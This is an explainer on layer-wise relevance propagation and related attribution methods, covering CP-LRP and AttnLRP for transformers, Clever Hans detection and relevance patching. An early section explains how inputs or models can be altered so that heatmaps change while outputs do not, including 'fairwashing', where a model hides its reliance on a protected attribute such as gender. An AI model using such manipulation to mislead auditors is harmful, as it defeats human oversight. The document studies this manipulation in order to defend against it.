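A heatmap can also change too much. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images that altered the heatmaps almost at will but left the network's output approximately constant. In their opening example, the new heatmap shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

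The jumps in LRP-0 scores described earlier show how this is possible. When $h_1$ switches on in the example network, the second input turns from red to blue while the output barely changes. An image classifier has very many such switching points, and an attacker can search for a small change that crosses the right ones. The z⁺ rule was much more stable than LRP-0 in Gibaru and Nyiri's test, but they used random changes, which are a far milder test than changes chosen to mislead.

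Dombrowski and colleagues relate the effect to the geometry of the function the network computes. From this they derive an upper limit on how far an explanation can be manipulated, and they use it to propose ways to make explanations more robust.

The supplier of a model can alter the model instead of the image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that suitable training can change explanations arbitrarily. The argument relies on real data filling only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Suppose that two features are always equal in the data, and that one model computes $f = x_1$ while another computes $g = x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1)$. The added term is zero for all real data, so both models make the same predictions on real data for any $c$. At (1, 1), gradient × input gives (1, 0) for $f$. For $g$ it gives (0, 1) if $c = 1$ and (−99, 100) if $c = 100$.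 All three pairs add up to the output of 1, so checking conservation would not reveal the change. If $x_1$ were a protected attribute such as gender, choosing $c = 1$ would remove it from the explanation without changing the model's predictions on real data.

The scores for $g$ are accurate in one sense, since they describe how $g$ would respond if the two features ever differed. They can be manipulated only along directions in which the data never vary. One possible defence is therefore to keep only the part of the gradient that points along the data. In the example, the data vary only along (1, 1), so this gives both models scores of 0.5 and 0.5. For photographs, nobody knows these directions exactly, so the defence depends on how accurately they can be estimated.

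The same is true of other explanation methods. Sixt and colleagues cite work that changed Grad-CAM maps arbitrarily by slightly modifying the network. They also cite a biased classifier built so that LIME and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) would not reveal its bias.

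## How does LRP work in transformers and language models?

The propagation rules described so far apply to layers that multiply their inputs by fixed, learned weights. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also multiply computed quantities by each other, and those rules don't specify how to divide relevance between these quantities. The two main extensions of LRP, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, divide it differently, and tests have given conflicting results about which is more faithful.

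A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. LRP assigns a relevance to each of these numbers and adds these relevances up to get the token's score. Image transformers split a picture into patches, which LRP scores in the same way.

### What attention computes

Attention lets each position in the text take in information from other positions. Learned weights turn every token's vector into three new vectors, called its query, key and value. The match score between positions $j$ and $i$ is the dot product of $j$'s query and $i$'s key, divided by the square root of their length $d$. The softmax function turns the match scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under these weights:

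$$z_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{z_{ji}}}{\sum_h e^{z_{jh}}} \qquad o_j = \sum_i A_{ji} v_i$$

Each attention layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Feed-forward layers process each position separately. Residual connections add the input of each attention or feed-forward layer to its output. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by its standard deviation.

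Suppose a position attends to two tokens whose values are the single numbers 6 and 2. With match scores of 1.10 and 0, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. If 0.75 and 0.25 were learned weights, LRP-0 would divide a relevance of 5 into 4.5 and 0.5. But the model computes them from the tokens, so perhaps they should receive some of the relevance too. The proportional rule can't split relevance between an attention weight and the value it multiplies, because the rule divides a sum among its terms, not a product between its factors. The softmax and LayerNorm cause a similar problem because both divide by a number that depends on the input.

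### The precedent in recurrent networks

The question of how LRP should handle products had already come up with recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a memory of what came before. In a common type, the LSTM, gates with values between 0 and 1 control how much of a signal enters or stays in the memory. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 6, the result is 3.

When a gate multiplies a signal in an LSTM, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* gives all the relevance of the product to the signal. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, call this the signal-take-all rule. They also mention a similar rule for specially modified LSTMs that gives each factor half the relevance. For attention, CP-LRP uses the signal-take-all rule and AttnLRP uses the equal split.

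Before either of these, researchers had applied the standard rules to transformers with mixed success. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure the relevance of attention heads but did not propagate relevance back to the input tokens. Other early versions did, but they could become numerically unstable.

### CP-LRP

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why gradient × input, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network, no longer conserves relevance in a transformer.

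LayerNorm causes the larger loss. It turns the vector (1, 3), with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, into (−1, 1). Doubling the vector to (2, 6) also doubles the mean and the standard deviation, so the result is still (−1, 1). Because scaling the whole vector has no effect on the output, the scores from gradient × input must cancel out. In practice, LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, so a little of the total survives:

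$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is about a millionth.

The other cause is attention. Gradient × input divides the whole output among the values and also credits the tokens for their effect on the attention weights, so the total can be too high or too low. Ali and colleagues show that the error depends on the covariance between the match scores and the token vectors.

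Their solution is to treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviation as constants when computing relevance. Attention then becomes a weighted sum and LayerNorm a linear layer, and LRP-0 applies to both. In the attention example, the tokens receive relevances of 4.5 and 0.5. In the LayerNorm example, the second output is half of 3 minus half of 1, so its relevance of 1 splits into 1.5 and −0.5. Programmers only need to mark the two quantities as constants in the code and compute gradient × input as usual. Later authors call the method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

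For a sentiment model and a digit classifier, the CP-LRP scores added up to roughly the model's output. The small differences probably came from biases. For the digit classifier, the gradient × input scores added up to almost the opposite of the output.

Ali and colleagues then compared explanation methods on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. They started from an empty input, added the most relevant parts first, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. CP-LRP had the best score on all nine. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from movie reviews, gradient × input scored 0.847. Holding only the attention weights constant raised the score to 0.855, holding only the standard deviation constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908. On IMDB, which contains whole reviews, holding only the attention weights constant lowered the score from 0.920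 to 0.911. Most of the improvement therefore came from holding LayerNorm's standard deviation constant, and the evidence for doing the same with the attention weights was much weaker.

### AttnLRP, rule by rule

CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance. Suppose a prompt contains a passage and a question, and the question affects one head only by directing its attention to the right sentence. CP-LRP credits the sentence through this head and the question gets nothing. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, pass relevance through the attention weights as well. They use these rules:

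- *Linear layers.* LRP-ε in language models. In image transformers, LRP-γ in most layers, because the gradients are noisier there.
- *Activation functions.* Relevance passes through unchanged, as in other networks.
- *Products.* Each of $N$ factors receives $1/N$ of the relevance. With a baseline of zero, this is also the Shapley value, since the product is zero until the last factor arrives.
- *Attention output.* LRP-ε first divides the relevance of $o_j$ among the terms $A_{ji} v_i$. The product rule then gives half of each share to the attention weight and half to the value. Match scores are also sums of products, so queries and keys divide their relevance in the same way.
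- *Softmax.* The relevance of a match score is
$$R_{z_i} = z_i \Big( R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_h R_{A_h} \Big)$$
- *Normalization.* Relevance passes unchanged through the division by the standard deviation. LRP-ε handles the subtraction of the mean, so the result is essentially that of CP-LRP.

The softmax rule is gradient × input for this one step. A positive match score gains relevance if its attention weight received more than its proportional share, which is the weight times the total relevance. In the example, the weights 0.75 and 0.25 receive relevances of 2.25 and 0.25, a total of 2.5. The first weight's share is 0.75 × 2.5 = 1.875, so the first match score receives 1.10 × (2.25 − 1.875) ≈ 0.41. The second match score receives no relevance because it is zero.

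| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first token | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Value of the second token | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Queries and keys together | 0 | 0.41 |
| Absorbed by the softmax | 0 | 2.09 |

Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by comparing it to the relevance assigned to a bias. Even if all match scores are zero, the softmax still gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$, which no token causes. They consider the relevance preserved because LRP also assigns relevance to biases. However, the token scores in the heatmap no longer add up to the logit.

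The argument also has an odd consequence when both match scores are zero. The head then averages the values 6 and 2 and outputs 4, as an average pooling layer would. LRP would pass all 4 units of relevance to the pooling layer's inputs, but AttnLRP passes only half of them to the head's values and loses the rest in the softmax.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the AttnLRP rules from deep Taylor decomposition, but they expand the softmax around the actual input and the normalization around zero. Sixt and Landgraf's objection that the theory doesn't specify which reference point to use applies here too, so the case for AttnLRP depends mostly on its test results.

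### How AttnLRP performed

The main test was much like the symmetric relevance gain, applied to tokens. Achtibat and colleagues ran it with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on IMDB reviews and on next-word prediction for Wikipedia. For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, they used questions from the SQuAD v2 dataset and checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the answer in the passage. This check mainly tests plausibility.

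| Method | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, token in answer | Flan-T5, token in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

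Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace how information flows between tokens. The version in the table also weights the matrices by gradients, and it came close to AttnLRP on three of the four tasks. AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time. On Mixtral, it marked the answer more precisely than AttnLRP, with an overlap of 0.83 between its positive scores and the answer, compared with 0.72 for AttnLRP.

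The gap between CP-LRP and AttnLRP depended on the architecture. The two methods gave similar results on Flan-T5, which has only standard attention. The feed-forward layers of Llama 2 and Mixtral also multiply computed quantities, and Mixtral has a router that uses a softmax to weight several alternative feed-forward networks. Achtibat and colleagues added their rules one kind of layer at a time. On Mixtral, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the new attention rules, to 0.78 with the feed-forward rule and to 0.96 with the router rule. On Wikipedia, it rose from 7.85 to 9.49 and then to 10.93. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from the rules for layers other than attention.

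On the image transformer ViT-B-16, the rule for linear layers affected the scores far more than the rule for attention. With LRP-ε in all linear layers, CP-LRP scored 2.53 and AttnLRP 2.79. With LRP-γ in most of them, they scored 6.06 and 6.19, compared with 4.71 for KernelSHAP. Achtibat and colleagues had used this kind of test to search for the best LRP rules. This favours both LRP versions, although they also tuned several of the other methods.

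AttnLRP is fast but needs a lot of memory. It can save memory by recomputing activations instead of storing them, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Methods that remove one token at a time are much slower on long texts. But with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, they could explain the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a 4,096-token text, while AttnLRP ran out of memory.

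Arras and colleagues later found a faster way to compute AttnLRP. They replace each product with the sum of two halves, and the software treats one half as a constant. The product keeps its value but its gradient is halved, so gradient × input gives each factor half the relevance. This method was about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the LXT library at the time.

### Does the order of multiplication matter?

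The main criticism of AttnLRP comes from You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. They first show that the product rule is not implementation invariant. Their example is $x_1 x_2 x_3 = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$, which a program can compute in two ways:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule for $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
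| Product rule for $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first row, half of the 24 goes to $x_3$ and half to the product of the other two, which then divide their 12 equally. Both rows conserve relevance, but the scores depend on where the programmer put the brackets. Leave-one-out scores don't depend on the brackets, but each factor gets 24 because setting any of them to zero removes the whole output, so the scores add up to 72. Treating all three factors as one product would give each a relevance of 8, regardless of the order, and these scores add up to 24. You and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, in which LRP treats larger blocks of attention as a unit, just as canonization merges batch normalization with a neighbouring layer.

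They also tested the effect on small attention networks for MNIST digits, without a softmax. These networks give the same output whether they multiply queries and keys first or keys and values first, but the AttnLRP maps for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. The maps' correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.37, so implementation invariance did not make the method agree with leave-one-out.

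In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so a program can't swap their order. The example therefore proves that the rule depends on how the network is written, but it doesn't prove that this causes large errors in standard language models. The problem applies directly to some newer architectures that use linear attention without a softmax.

### CP-LRP, AttnLRP and leave-one-out

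You and colleagues also compared the two methods on BERT, a language model from 2018, after fine-tuning it to classify the sentiment of SST sentences and IMDB reviews. They measured the correlation with leave-one-out scores, as well as the gap between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant tokens first:

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
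| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlates much more strongly with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap. On IMDB, CP-LRP does better on both measures, though its correlation is barely higher.

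The two SST results can both be true because leave-one-out scores are too low for features that carry the same evidence, as they were for the handwritten zero. Suppose a model's output is 6 if a review contains "great" or "superb", plus 1 if it contains "plot". A review with all three words gets 7. Its leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 1, because either adjective can replace the other. If a second heatmap gives scores of 3, 3 and 1, its correlation with leave-one-out is −1. But removing the words with the highest scores in this heatmap first gives outputs of 7, 7, 1 and 0, including the starting value, for an average of 3.75. The leave-one-out order removes "plot" first and gives 7, 6, 6 and 0, for an average of 4.75, so the second heatmap lowers the output more on average.

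The first row of the table suggests that this happens in BERT too. On IMDB, the gap for leave-one-out is less than half the gap for either LRP version. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, so correlation with leave-one-out is a doubtful measure of faithfulness for them. It is a more convincing measure for short sentences, where CP-LRP had its clear lead.

You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to the softmax rule. When match scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal and a small change to one score has a limited effect, but removing a token can have a large effect that the local gradient doesn't predict. Replacing AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in individual layers helped most in the middle and later layers of BERT. They didn't test larger models, and they removed tokens by masking them, which may produce inputs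 unlike the training data.

### No single winner across language models

Arras and colleagues tested both versions on a task with a better-defined answer. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", so an explanation of why the model prefers "are" to "is" should highlight "keys". They used about 29,000 real sentences and explained the difference between the two verb forms' logits. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject:

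| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

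ALTI-Logit also divides the logit and treats attention weights as constants, but it doesn't pass relevance back through the feed-forward layers. It did best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP did best on Llama. On BERT base, the size of the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences, since the models have mostly similar components. So a result for one model family is weak evidence about another, even on the same task.

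The test assumes that a model which chooses the correct verb form relied on the subject. This assumption is reasonable here, but the test also needs accurate labels. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in the sentence, even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting the labels raised one of ALTI-Logit's scores on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

### Positions and computation graphs

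Attention alone ignores word order, so transformers need to encode each token's position. Some add a position vector to the token's vector, while many recent language models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Ali and colleagues assigned relevance to the input vectors after adding the positions, so each token's score mixes the effects of the word and its place in the text. *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) calls positional attribution the missing ingredient in explaining transformers.

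Suppose a model responds strongly to whatever token comes first. If only words have scores, the heatmap makes it look as if the first word's meaning mattered. When the model adds position vectors to the word embeddings, LRP can separate the effects of meaning and position with its usual rule for sums. This is harder when the model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, because position then acts only through the attention weights, so CP-LRP gives it no relevance.

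Most LRP software assigns rules by layer type, so each new kind of layer needs a new rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which works on the computation graph instead. This graph is the record of individual operations, such as additions and multiplications, that deep learning software keeps for computing gradients. DynamicLRP runs the model, stores the information LRP needs with each operation in the graph, and then works backwards from the output. An operation normally passes relevance on only after it has received relevance from every later operation that used its result.

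The graph doesn't store every value that LRP needs. For example, LRP divides relevance at an addition in proportion to the two terms, but the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on them, so the software doesn't need to keep them. When DynamicLRP can't yet compute the relevance, it uses placeholders called promises. It then records how each operation it passes through computes its result and would divide relevance, and fills in the numbers later.

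This makes it easier to apply LRP to a new architecture, but the scores can still depend on how someone wrote the model. For example, $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ and $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ are equal but have different graphs, so halving the relevance at every multiplication would give different scores for the two.

### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba process long texts without attention. Like recurrent networks, they update a memory, or state, at each token:

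$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In Mamba, the factors $B_t$ and $C_t$ and the effective value of $A_t$ depend on the current token, so the model again multiplies computed quantities. Arras and colleagues credit Rezaei Jafari and others with extending LRP to these models in 2024, using the same technique of treating some quantities as constants and computing gradient × input. If all three factors are treated as constants, each update is a weighted sum, so the usual rules divide its relevance between the old state and the current token. LRP then propagates the old state's share further back. As with CP-LRP, a token receives no relevance for its influence on the factors, for example when it makes the model discard earlier information.

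### What a map over the prompt explains

Several papers from 2026 used these methods as tools for other research. *CRANE* (2026) scores neurons in multilingual language models, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses token relevance to reduce false statements as a model generates its answer. Both describe relevance as conserved, although they rely on AttnLRP's rules, which relax strict conservation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analyses language models' failures on realistic benchmarks, acknowledges this and uses AttnLRP because of its faithfulness. The evidence for that faithfulness comes from the comparisons above, which all used models from 2024 or earlier and did not test long chains of reasoning.

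Long answers are hard to explain with LRP because it explains one logit at a time. A language model computes each new token from the prompt and the tokens generated so far, so a 300-token answer has 300 relevance maps, each covering one more token than the last.

Suppose a prompt asks how many eggs are in 3 boxes of 4, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12, so there are 12 eggs". For the second "12", LRP might assign a relevance of 9 to the first "12" and only 1 to the whole prompt. This would be sensible, because the model can copy the number it has just written. But if a plot shows only the prompt and rescales its colours, "3" and "4" may look decisive, even though 90% of the relevance went to the first "12", which the plot omits.

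To trace relevance back to the prompt, one can also explain the first "12" and connect the two maps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes a method for tracing a model's reasoning to its input. Connecting the maps requires an extra assumption, because they divide different logits. Neither map describes the selection of the first "12", and a different token there could have led to a different continuation.

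One can also add up the logits of all answer tokens and explain the sum, as Achtibat and colleagues did for the name "Ibn Sina". This works for a short answer, but in a long one, many tokens only keep the sentence grammatical, and together they can outweigh the few that state the claim.

The relevance map for a token depends on whether LRP explains that token's logit alone or the difference between its logit and another token's. Suppose that in a question about the capital of France, "capital" adds 5 to the logits of both "Paris" and "London", while "France" adds 4 to "Paris" and 1 to "London". An explanation of the "Paris" logit ranks "capital" first, but an explanation of the difference between the two logits gives "capital" 0 and "France" 3. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* explains differences of this kind, which helps show why a model chose a wrong token over the right one.

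These maps don't show what the model would have written without a particular sentence in the prompt. Finding out requires deleting the sentence and generating the answer again, several times if the model picks its tokens at random.

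## What can relevance inside the network reveal?

LRP assigns a relevance score to every hidden neuron as it works back to the input, but an ordinary heatmap shows only the input scores. The hidden scores indicate which internal features contributed to an output. Comparing many heatmaps can also reveal patterns that are hard to see in any one of them. Researchers have used both approaches to find faults in image classifiers and, more recently, to locate the parts of language models responsible for a particular behaviour.

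### A horse classifier and a copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on photographs from the Pascal VOC 2007 collection. One was a Fisher vector model, a refined kind of Bag of Words classifier, and the other was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The two models recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 80.45% and 81.60%.

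In the heatmaps, the neural network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while much of the Fisher vector model's lay on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets had such a tag, so relying on it did not lower the test score. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

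When they then removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show that the tag alone could change the decision.

The same model recognised boats mainly by the water. Boats in front of the horizon received negative relevance because they covered some of it.

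### Clustering the heatmaps of a whole dataset

Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps carefully. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sorts them into groups for a person to look at:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
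3. Link each heatmap to the few others that are most similar to it. The links form a matrix $W$, in which $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between heatmaps $i$ and $j$.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each heatmap's links. The number of eigenvalues near zero, before the first large jump, suggests the number of clusters.
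5. Assign the heatmaps to clusters and inspect some from each.

Suppose there are four heatmaps, with links of strength 1 between the first and second and between the third and fourth. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two separate clusters. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the second heatmap to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The jump after the second value still indicates two clusters.

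For the Fisher vector model, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport. In the other two, it was on the copyright tag, with portrait-format pictures in one group and landscape-format pictures in the other. Clustering the photographs themselves or the neural network's heatmaps did not reveal these groups.

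The neural network had a different problem: it had learned to use padding as evidence of aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected its heatmaps by eye. The network needed square images, so they had filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips in aeroplane images. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

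The two groups for the same tag also point to a weakness of SpRAy. It compares heatmaps cell by cell, so the grouping depends on where the relevant feature is in the image as well as what it is. A tag that appeared in random places would therefore be harder to find.

Researchers can also compare heatmaps over the course of training. Lapuschkin and colleagues saved 200 versions of a network that was learning the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. For each object, they divided its share of the relevance by its share of the screen area. The ball became relevant first, then the paddle. After about 40 to 50 stages of training, relevance began to shift to the edges of the wall, a change that gradient maps did not show. The network had learned to dig tunnels there, which let the ball bounce behind the bricks.

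### Relevance through one channel at a time

A heatmap shows where the relevance lies but not what the network detected there. If a face classifier has high relevance around the eyes, the reason could be their shape or the wrinkles beside them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* separates such possibilities by letting relevance pass only through chosen hidden neurons:

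$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, m_k R_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 for the chosen neurons and 0 for the others in the same layer. The same mask works with other propagation rules.

In the example network from the earlier sections, the mask splits the LRP-0 scores of 7 and −2 into two maps. The map through $h_1$ has scores of 6 and −4, and the map through $h_2$ has scores of 1 and 2.

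In an image network, the unit examined is usually a whole channel, meaning all the neurons that apply the same filter at different positions. In one study, the ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, mainly marked the bird's head. But the channel with the most total relevance responded to a dotted texture on the body. Both results can be correct, because weak relevance spread over a large area can add up to more than strong relevance in a small spot.

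To interpret a channel, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most strongly. Relevance maximization instead collects the images in which the channel is most relevant to a chosen class. These two sets of images can differ considerably. In one layer of VGG-16, several channels that responded to buttons and keys had partly similar activations on the same picture. For a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed.

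The researchers named these concepts based on their own interpretation of the example images, and one concept may be spread over several channels. Similar maps also do not prove that two channels detect the same thing, as Gu and colleagues' toyshop picture showed.

The method also found a watermark in ImageNet. In a picture of a safe, relevance lay on a band across the middle that contained faint writing. The researchers set the 20 most relevant channels for this area to zero, one after another. The channels helped the prediction, but the network could recognise the safe without them. One of the channels was also relevant for whistles, mops, screws and can openers, and many of those pictures had similar watermarks.

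### A user study with a black border

In the same paper, the researchers tested whether these explanations help non-experts. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks and trained one to rely on a thick black border around the image. They then recruited 25 people for each explanation method on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them whether the border had influenced the predictions.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
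|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Participants who saw concept relevance propagation were also significantly more accurate than those who saw ordinary LRP or SHAP. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but did little better than chance. Those who saw concept relevance propagation were almost as confident, but rated its explanations the least clear.

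The participants knew which feature to look for, so the study measured how well they could check for a suspected fault, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Even with the best method, they said the border had an influence in more than a quarter of the cases where it had none.

### Correcting the model

Many correction methods require information about which training images contain the spurious feature. They divide the data into groups by class and feature, such as horses with a tag, horses without one, and other images with or without one. The rare groups matter most because the shortcut fails on them.

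Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods on image classifiers that had already learned a shortcut:

| Method | What it does | Needs group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on a small, balanced set of images | Yes |
| Group DRO | Trains the network to minimise the loss of its worst group | Yes |
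| P-ClArC | Removes the direction that represents the feature from the hidden activations | Yes |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction during training | Yes |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds edited images that break the link between feature and class | No |

Suppose that 95% of the horse pictures have a tag and an average loss of 0.1, while the other 5% have no tag and an average loss of 2. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the pictures, which is 0.195, whereas Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, which is 2.

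Delzer and Bender deliberately made the conditions difficult. They used little data, the spurious feature was very strongly linked to the class, and the validation images used to choose settings had the same link. They tested each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved the classifiers most consistently. SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and very small groups, which limits the methods that depend on its labels. Choosing good settings was also unreliable because the validation set contained so few images from the rare groups.

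This is only indirect support for LRP. CFKD, the most successful method, uses counterfactual images instead of relevance scores, and Bender is one of its developers. The study used LRP mainly to find the groups through SpRAy, and that step was often an obstacle.

### Attention heads in machine translation

Researchers often want to know which attention heads or feed-forward layers in a transformer produced an output. An early study, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used LRP in 2019 to score the heads in a translation model's encoder, which processes the source sentence. In each layer, a few heads were much more relevant than the rest.

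Many of the relevant heads had a recognisable role. Some almost always attended to the previous or next word, and others linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In the first layer, the most relevant head attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon word. This head usually spread its attention over several words, so ranking heads by how sharply they focus would have missed it.

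The researchers then removed heads to see whether the model needed them. They gave each head a gate and trained the encoder to close as many gates as possible, without using LRP scores. On English–Russian translation of news and similar text, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The heads for neighbouring words and grammar were removed last, which agrees with the LRP ranking. However, the encoder's other weights could adapt while the gates closed. The small loss therefore shows that a model with 10 encoder heads can translate well, but not that the original model made no use of the other 38.

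### Relevance patching

Activation patching tests one component of a language model directly. For example, the model should complete the prompt "Ben and Anna went to the park. Ben gave a ball to" with "Anna". In a second prompt, Anna gives the ball and the answer is "Ben". Researchers run the model on the first prompt, replace one component's activation with its activation from the second, and measure how far the model's preference for "Anna" falls. Repeating this for every component of a large model takes a lot of computation.

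Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

$$\text{attribution patching: } (n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n} \qquad\qquad \text{RelP: } (n' - n) \cdot \rho_n$$

Here $n$ and $n'$ are the component's activations on the two prompts, $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the two answers' logits, and $\rho_n$ is the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get that activation's relevance. RelP treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, but splits relevance equally at the gates in feed-forward layers, as AttnLRP does. Both patching estimates need two forward passes and one backward pass.

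The difference is easiest to see in a single activation function. Many language models use the SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$. At $x = 2$, the factor is 0.88 and the gradient is 1.09. LRP treats the factor as a constant, so $\rho$ is 0.88:

| Change in the input | True change in the output | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
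| From 2 to 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
| From 2 to 1 | −1.03 | −1.09 | −0.88 |

RelP is exact when the new input is zero, because LRP measures contributions from zero. For the smaller change, the gradient gives a closer estimate. RelP is therefore not more accurate at every step, and only a test can show whether it works better across a whole model.

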